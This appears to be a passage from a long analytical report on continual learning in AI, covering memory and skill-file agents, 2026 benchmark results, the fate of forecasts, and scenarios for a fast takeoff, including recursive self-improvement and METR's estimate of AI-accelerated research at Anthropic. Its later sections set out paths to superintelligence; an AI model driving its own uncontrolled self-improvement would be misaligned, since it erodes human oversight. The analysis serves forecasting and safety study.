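Running the copies is a bigger problem than storing them. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. If 50 people share one set of weights, the chips can read 200 gigabytes once and produce a token for each person. With 50 personal copies, they have to read 10,000 gigabytes to produce the same 50 tokens. Where reading is the main expense, serving each user costs about 50 times as much.

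The cost falls sharply if only a small part of the model is personal. If 1% of the weights differ between users, each user's part is 2 gigabytes. To serve 50 users, the chips read the shared 200 gigabytes once and then the 50 personal parts. That makes 300 gigabytes, one and a half times what they would read with no personal parts. Designs such as Titans, where only the memory network changes in use, could benefit from this. Cost is therefore a strong objection to giving everybody a full personal copy, but a much weaker one to giving them a small personal memory. It also matters less to a large firm, which could share one copy among thousands of employees. However, a small memory may not be able to hold everything a person learns in a job.

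### Notes, skill files and long contexts

In the other approach, the agent keeps everything it learns in its context window, in notes, or in skill files. A skill file contains instructions or code for a kind of task, and the agent loads it when a similar task comes up.

One agent of this kind played ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small games whose rules the player must discover. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the agent kept everything it knew as scripts and notes in one directory. People can read these files, so the researchers could count what the agent retained from one level to the next instead of guessing from its score. When a new level began, every model they tried stored its new knowledge separately and left the old knowledge unchanged. Outdated notes then made the agent play worse, until the researchers found a fix.

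A correct note can also do harm when an agent applies it to the wrong task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired computer code over 12 rounds and saved what it learned as skills. The researchers kept the skills the same and varied only which tasks the agent could use them on. This determined whether a skill that helped with one family of problems raised or lowered overall performance. In the sales assistant example, the rule about returns might be right for the monthly summary and wrong for the tax accounts. Changing a neural network's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, but a system with frozen weights can also lose ability by misapplying what it has learned.

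Results depend heavily on how well the model uses its files. *SCLATE* (2026) ran agent products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through simulated days and weeks of work and found that models differ widely in how they use the same software and memory. On *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 connected tasks in each of five fields, agents generally did better when they worked through the tasks in order, but the improvement varied a lot by model and field.

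### Separating learning from ability

An assistant that does well in its second month may have learned from the first, or it may have been that good from the start. To tell which, researchers need to know how the same system would have done without the first month's experience.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) made this comparison in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose table and column names the researchers disguised. It can look things up to 15 times per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer lookups. An agent that works out what the names mean can answer later questions with fewer lookups. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so the agent also has to discard some of what it learned.

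They ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. The normalised gain is

(score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A gain of 100% would mean that experience took the system from its starting level to the maximum. The researchers also report a reward, scaled so that 0 is the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 starting fresh and 100 is the maximum.

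| How the system kept its experience | Model | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9% |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1% |
| Mem0, which retrieves saved memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2% |

The last two rows show why the gain is needed, because GPT-5.4 with a notepad earned a higher reward than Sonnet with a notepad but learned less. Treating the averages as a single task gives a rough estimate of each model's score without experience. If Sonnet's score without experience is b, then (3.5 − b) ÷ (100 − b) = 0.182, so b is about −18. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about 0. Sonnet therefore rose from about −18 to 3.5, while GPT-5.4 rose from about 0 to 8 and finished higher because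 it started higher. The margins of error overlap for the two rewards but not for the two gains.

The best system captured only about a quarter of the improvement available. Agents often held on to an early belief even after feedback showed it was wrong. No system learned much in the task on disease studies, although experts had confirmed that there was a pattern to find.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than software built to manage memory. Their figures support this for notepads, but less clearly for Mem0, which had nearly the same gain as full history on the same model. The sequences were only tens of problems long, and full history would be harder to keep over a year's work. The researchers tested models released between December 2025 and April 2026, and did not test any method that changes weights.

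### Tests with connected tasks

Experience can help an agent only if its tasks have something in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, June 2026) compared task sequences built so that an agent could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures with ordinary sequences, where it often couldn't. Good and bad memory designs performed almost equally on the ordinary sequences. On those sequences and on new test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. A company that demonstrates its memory system on closely related tasks may therefore overstate how well it will work in an office.

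*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, uses much more realistic work but does not compare agents with ones that start fresh. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five levels. In one task, an agent maintains the design of a computer chip. It first reviews possible upgrades, then diagnoses a faulty counter, and eventually writes a notice of defects for customers, using its earlier findings. An agent must meet every requirement at one level, about 27 on average, before attempting the next.

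The best system, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 model, passed 42.2% of the levels. With feedback after a failure and one more try, it passed 47.7% and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across the 17 systems, the median improvement from the second try was 5.3 percentage points. This improvement combines the effect of the feedback with that of another attempt at the same work, so it does not measure continual learning.

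The overall scores don't isolate learning either. Opus 5 passed the first level in 86% of tasks but the fifth in only 23%. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would finish 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the tasks and pass 46% of all levels, almost the same as Opus 5's figures. Opus 5 may still have learned a good deal, since the later levels have more requirements. The researchers acknowledge that only a run in which the agent started fresh could show how much.

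In November 2026, Qin, Deng and colleagues tested five agents on series of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually allowing 30 minutes per problem (*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*). One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, while another started over each time.

The researchers measured both the final result and how early the agent found good solutions. For the second measure, they averaged the best score so far over the whole 30 minutes. For example, if two agents both end with a score of 80, but one jumps from 0 to 80 after 6 minutes and the other after 15, their averages are 64 and 40.

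Experience improved the speed measure for all five agents, by 3.0 to 21.3 points. Final results hardly changed for four of them, with differences between −0.9 and +0.4 points, while Sonnet 4.6 ended clearly better, by 7.6 points. The experienced copies led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time allowed, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from a quicker or better start, and the researchers found no general improvement in how agents worked after that.

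In another experiment, agents started fresh but received written lessons from earlier problems. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lessons from an unrelated series improved the final result about as much as relevant ones did. This makes it doubtful that the agents were using the content of the lessons, though most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

### What companies had released

By early December 2026, memory was an ordinary feature of AI products. Meta offered memory features in Muse Wonder, and agents such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork had built-in ways to save memories and skills. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks continual learners in five tiers and places Claude Cowork and Codex on the first, where fixed rules determine what the agent keeps and reuses. It also reports signs of the second, where the agent makes those decisions itself and checks what it has learned. An agent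 on the third tier could adapt how it learns to an unfamiliar field without people designing a new procedure for it, which is closer to what employers expect of a new employee.

No leading company had publicly released a frontier model that updates its own weights while in use. The self-editing model that made news in November came from a preprint, and *Continual Learning Exam* and Continual AutoResearch both kept the models' weights fixed. This fits Liang Wenfeng's admission to investors in May. A company may have had a better system in private.

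### Whether notes can be enough

If external memory counts as continual learning, the remaining work is mostly to improve it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, think notes and context are enough for continual learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies how the brain learns, thinks they cannot be enough.

One argument for notes is that organisations already depend on them. A new employee learns much of her job from manuals, old emails and other people's files, and a model can read all of these in minutes. A model can also save a skill as a working program, which it can run again without having to work out the method. Notes also have an advantage over changed weights when a company releases a better model. The new model can read the old notes and may understand them better than its predecessor did, whereas changes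 to the old model's weights would probably have to be made again.

The case against notes is that they don't change the model that reads them. Someone who studies a new branch of mathematics for five years gains concepts that make the next idea easy to grasp. If she wrote down everything she learned and then lost her memory, reading her notebooks would not immediately make her a mathematician again, because she would reach the later pages without the understanding she had built up from the earlier ones. A frozen model starts every session in this position. It can rebuild some of the understanding as it reads, but each time it has to do so with the concepts it acquired in training. This hardly matters for a rule about returned goods, because the model already knows what returns and bonuses are, but it would matter a lot in a field whose basic ideas nobody had thought of when the model was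 trained.

So the two sides may be right about different kinds of work. Much office work consists of familiar ideas in an unfamiliar arrangement, and good notes could help an assistant a lot with that. Byrnes's view is most plausible for research that builds new concepts on one another for years. The 2026 benchmarks can't settle the dispute, because their tasks are short and mostly use ideas that models already have. Notes did poorly on these benchmarks, but that doesn't show that changing the weights would do better, since nobody ran a weight-changing system on the same tests.

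The distinction may become less clear. An agent with frozen weights could train a small neural network for one job, such as recognising a laboratory's slides, and save it as a tool. The whole system would then have learned something that nobody could easily write down.

### Which forecasts came true

| Stage | Weights change in use | Notes, files and context |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Yes, in research models | Yes |
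| Working product | None publicly known from a leading company | Yes, by 2025 |
| Human-level performance | No | No |
| Wide use | No | Yes, for simple memory features |

In early December, Sholto Douglas's forecast of a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026 had a few weeks left. If continual learning requires changes to the weights, the forecast had almost certainly failed, unless an unpublished laboratory result counts. If notes and context are enough, the forecast is easier to defend, since some agents measurably improved with experience. But products with saved notes existed before he made the forecast, so he can't have been predicting those. It is also hard to call the results satisfying when the best system in June captured a quarter of the possible gain and most agents in November did not improve with experience. If the standard is an assistant that learns a job as well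 as a person does, the forecast was wrong under either definition.

Douglas did say "probably", so one miss does not show that he was badly calibrated.

Patel's forecast of an early version in 2026 came true if better memory and skill files count as one, though his saxophone comparison suggests he might not accept them. It is too early to judge his forecast of human-level learning, which is not due until the 2030s, or Karpathy's estimate of about a decade.

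A numerical target would have made these forecasts easier to judge. Douglas could not have named a score on Continual Learning Bench, which came out six months after he spoke, but a forecaster making the same prediction for 2027 could name one, such as a normalised gain of 60%.

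## Whether continual learning would bring a fast takeoff

Even if human-like continual learning arrives soon, a fast takeoff may not follow. Dwarkesh Patel, Steven Byrnes and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about what could drive one. Patel describes many copies of one model pooling what they learn at work. Byrnes expects a new, brain-like learning method that needs little further research. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to speed up AI research first, and that research to produce continual learning.

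### Copies that pool their experience

Patel sketched his scenario in his first essay on the subject, published through the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), and developed it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

1. An AI company builds a model that learns on the job about as well as a person does.
2. Customers put copies of it to work in thousands of different jobs, and each copy learns from its own work.
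3. The company combines what the copies have learned in a single model.
4. That model can soon do almost any job, so it may amount to a superintelligence even if nobody improves its learning algorithm again.

The scenario assumes that experience from one job is useful in others and that the company can combine what different copies of the model learn. Merging their lessons is conceivable because copies of a neural network have the same structure, whereas a surgeon can't merge her memory with a colleague's.

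Suppose 10,000 copies each gain one day's experience a day. If n copies do a particular job, and a fraction t of what the other copies learn is useful in it, the experience available for that job grows each day by

n + t(10,000 − n) days.

| Transfer between jobs (illustrative) | Every copy in a different job | 100 copies in each of 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10,000 days | 10,000 days |
| One tenth | 1,001 days | 1,090 days |
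| None | 1 day | 100 days |

If everything the copies learned were transferred to the model, it would gain 40 years' experience every day, assuming 250 working days a year. If a tenth were transferred, it would gain about four years' experience a day. If nothing were transferred, a copy that was the only one doing its job would gain experience no faster than a human employee.

These figures assume that a model learns as much from a day's work as a person does, but today's models learn much less. A reply to Patel's December essay, apparently by Kokotajlo, describes a hypothetical group of AI agents that needs 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something. Dividing the table's figures by 1,000 gives ten days of human-equivalent learning per day with full transfer, about one day with one-tenth transfer, and a tenth of a day for 100 copies that learn only from each other. The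 same 10,000 copies could learn a job ten times faster or ten times slower than a person, depending on how much of each copy's learning transfers to the others, which nobody has measured.

Pooling 10,000 days of experience is also different from having a 40-year career. After one day, each of the company's 10,000 copies has had only its first day, and none has seen whether a customer comes back after six months. The company could place copies in projects at different stages, but each copy would still have to wait to see how its own decisions turned out. Some experience also can't be gathered in bulk. The reply's example is winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

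Combining the lessons raises practical problems too. A law firm won't want its rivals to use a model that has learned from its clients' files. If only one employer in five agreed to share, the 1,001 days in the table would fall to about 201. Lessons can also conflict. If one shop subtracts returned goods from the month of the sale and another from the month of the return, a model trained on both has to learn which shop uses which rule.

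The cost of serving customers is perhaps less of an obstacle here than for personal models, because merging the copies gives everyone the same weights again, though each copy still has to keep its own changes between mergers. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that the first applications will be updates that a company computes separately and then shares among many customers. Such a system would pool experience slowly, and only where customers allowed it.

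### Gradual or sudden arrival

Patel doesn't expect the first step of his scenario to happen all at once, though a sudden, complete solution might decide the race between companies. He compares continual learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He thinks one company will make some initial progress, and its rivals will work out how by using the product and then improve on it slightly. He also points out that earlier, supposedly self-reinforcing advantages, such as data from chatbot users, have not given any company a decisive lead.

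He also expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants might each learn a lot, but the millionth is unlikely to see something important that all the others missed. He suggests that total learning might follow a power law in the number of copies. If it grew with the square root, for example, 10,000 copies would together learn only as much as 100 copies whose lessons didn't overlap.

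Gradual improvement in ability can produce a sudden change in usefulness. Suppose a firm pays a person $100 to write a report, or $40 to check an AI's draft. The firm has to check every draft whether the AI gets 90% or 98% of them right, so each report still costs at least $40. Once mistakes are rare enough that nobody needs to check, the firm pays only to run the model, which might cost $1. To employers, the AI would seem to have arrived suddenly, and wide use could follow quickly. But a fast takeoff requires a rapid rise in what AI can do, and in this example the AI has only become slightly more reliable.

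Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting online, doubts that learning on the job would by itself make a model much more capable. He argues that models get broad but shallow abilities from predicting text, and strong but narrow ones from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An assistant could learn a firm's documents and habits and become far more useful there without becoming a better scientist. He thinks AGI needs reinforcement learning that works on tasks of every kind, which continual learning doesn't necessarily provide.

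Nesov therefore thinks continual learning won't necessarily bring AGI forward in 2026–2028. He accepts that it could greatly increase the use of AI and so help pay for much larger training systems by 2028–2030. He makes an exception for a model that sets itself practice tasks with checkable answers and trains on them, because that would go beyond adapting to a workplace.

The *Overhang* essay gives a reason to expect more from better memory. Errors from repeated summaries add up on long tasks, and a model that kept its knowledge in its weights instead might work coherently for days or weeks. The essay compares this possible gain with the improvement that came when reinforcement learning taught models to reason for longer.

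Nesov and the essay disagree about whether poor memory or shallow ability holds models back on long tasks. In the Continual AutoResearch experiments, experience made most agents faster but hardly improved their final results. This fits Nesov's view slightly better, although the problems were short and the agents' weights stayed fixed.

### A brain-like method that needs little more work

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) describes a scenario that AI safety researchers commonly discussed a decade or two ago. In this scenario, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Interest faded as language models improved gradually on ever more chips, but Byrnes still expects something like it.

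1. Researchers discover a learning method much closer to the brain's than the one behind language models. A system that uses it learns in the same way before and after release.
2. The method does nothing impressive at first, so it attracts little attention.
3. Once it shows real promise, very little further research separates it from superintelligence. Byrnes guesses 30 person-years or less.
4. The system needs so little computing power that existing chips can run a great many copies.

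All of this assumes that human intelligence depends mostly on a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers could find. Byrnes thinks about 90% of the brain starts out with essentially random connections and learns during life. If so, a programmer would have to reproduce the learning method but not most of what an adult knows. His figure is disputed, and even if it is right, the algorithm could still be complicated.

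A calculation by Ryan Greenblatt shows why the fourth step could be so dramatic. He estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which would equal about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. If AI learned as much from each experience as the best people do, with about the same amount of computing, companies would already have enough chips to make vastly superhuman systems almost immediately.

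Greenblatt expects other routes to succeed first. He notes that if learning this efficiently takes a lot of computing power, superintelligence might not follow quickly. Nobody has a brain-like method, so nobody knows how much computing power one would need.

The third step fits poorly with how most inventions develop. The Wright brothers needed nearly two years to get from their first powered flights to a practical aeroplane, and jumps like the one AI Impacts found with explosives are uncommon. But software is much quicker to change and test than an aeroplane, and a method that worked on a few chips could move to a large data centre within days. This makes Byrnes's short delay between first demonstration and superintelligence more plausible than it would be for a physical machine, though 30 person-years is still a guess.

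The system would also have to learn things it couldn't work out by thinking. A clinical trial that follows patients for a year would still take at least a year if a superintelligence designed it. But mathematics, programming and much of AI research give much faster feedback, so a system could become superhuman in those fields first.

If Byrnes is right, public discussion would be a poor guide to takeoff, because few people would be talking about the important method. A surge of interest in giving language models better memories would be largely unrelated to that method.

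### Automated research first

Kokotajlo reverses the causal order. In his reply to Patel's June essay, and in *AI 2027*, automated research produces human-like continual learning.

1. AI systems become better programmers than any human. They still learn poorly on the job, so companies retrain them on new data every week and eventually every day.
2. These systems speed up the search for better algorithms.
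3. The faster research finds a better way to learn from experience. In *AI 2027* this happens partway through 2027, after a clumsy early version.
4. Automated researchers that can also learn like people speed up progress further, until they produce superintelligence.

That is why Kokotajlo gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, about four years earlier than Patel's date for the same odds. The December reply to Patel forecast that the sequence would take longer than *AI 2027* had shown.

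The scenario assumes that AI can do most AI research before it can learn as well as a person. Patel, writing about automated researchers solving continual learning, finds this very implausible. Greenblatt thinks full automation of AI research will probably come before AI matches the best people at learning from a few examples. He thinks developers can make up for slow learning by giving models huge numbers of practice tasks and by teaching a skill once for all copies of a model.

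Computing power limits the second step, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Patel points out that the computing used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, electricity and money will end that pace around 2030. His even-odds date for human-like learning is 2032, after the expected slowdown, while Kokotajlo's is 2028. The same discovery might therefore lead to a much slower takeoff in Patel's timeline than in Kokotajlo's.

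Outsiders can begin to test this scenario now, unlike the other two, because AI companies already use AI in their research. Sarma and colleagues say that how much AI speeds up AI research is the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains.

### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

A speedup in research doesn't necessarily lead to further speedups. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model AI progress as a set of feedback loops in which better AI leads to more research, which leads to better AI. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

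Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5%, and that extra output improves AI by another 4%. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. Each round of improvement is then 0.4 times the size of the last, so the rounds of 10%, 4%, 1.6% and so on add up to about 17%. If the product were 1.2, the initial 10% improvement would lead to one of 12%, then 14.4%, and the acceleration would sustain itself.

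In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues found that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, which resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. It adds that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. A single measurement of speed therefore can't show whether a takeoff has started.

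Anthropic has defined a warning threshold for itself, which it reaches when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 it said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

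In September the company still found no sustained twofold acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, claimed a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

An outside assessment in November gave a higher figure, after METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the warning threshold in July.

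Much of the estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies' models are more closely tuned to benchmarks.

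METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress had doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

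METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which makes its estimate more credible than one from the company. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but crossing the threshold would commit it to further safety and security measures. Its public statement in August was more cautious than its private estimate, the opposite of what one would expect from hype.

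### Why a doubling matters, and what could stop it

Some readers of the METR report think a takeoff may be close. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be making the researchers themselves far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra treats AI progress as the product of more computing and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast to double the total rate (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Improving algorithms takes labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement without more chips takes nine times as much labour (3² = 9). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to perhaps ten, because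 researchers use up the easier ideas faster when they work faster.

Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model gave a similar figure, saying that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but that is no reason to think that people's judgment of their productivity has improved too.

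Cotra's model also shows how much a shortage of chips can slow a takeoff. For progress to go from double to quadruple its original speed, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast as they originally did, which would take 49 times the original labour, even before the easy ideas ran out. A company could never hire that many good researchers, but it might get the equivalent labour from better AI. A fast takeoff would then depend on whether AI labour grows faster than its returns shrink.

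Doubling the speed of progress once would not produce a fast takeoff, because ten years of progress would still take five years. A fast takeoff would require the speed to keep rising. If it started at double and doubled again after every two years' worth of progress, each two years' worth would take 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, and ten years of progress would take about 23 months. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration, but its data cover about one year of rising speed, which isn't enough to establish a compounding trend.

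Other evidence is less dramatic. Five weeks before the METR report, Naam (2026) made a sceptical case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Newer statements from other companies are suggestive but hard to evaluate. *2027*, a personal newsletter post, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was getting onto a "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement. It also reports that OpenAI rated one of its Astra models High for AI self-improvement in November. Neither is an independent measure of how fast research was moving.

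### What faster research implies for continual learning

The METR finding supports the early steps of Kokotajlo's scenario and weakens Patel's objection to it. If AI did account for most of a doubling, systems that learn poorly on the job can still speed up research a lot. As far as the public knows, the models' weights were fixed while they did this work, though the redactions mean Anthropic's internal models may learn in some better way. People were still directing the work at Anthropic, mostly using models as research assistants, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own.

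The finding is not evidence that continual learning itself would bring a takeoff. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, but much of the value of learning on the job comes from poorly specified ones, such as working out what a particular manager wants. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI with research benchmarks, from broad ones, which help with economically valuable work in general. A company could double an AI's narrow abilities without improving its broad ones much. METR also did not test whether copies in different jobs can pool their experience, or whether a brain-like method exists.

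Faster research could still bring continual learning sooner. For example, if AI doubled the speed of this research from five to ten times the past average, the chance of human-level performance within two years would rise from 22% to 36% under the earlier rule of thumb. This assumes that work on continual learning speeds up as much as work on well-specified tasks, which seems optimistic because tests of long-term memory take a long time.
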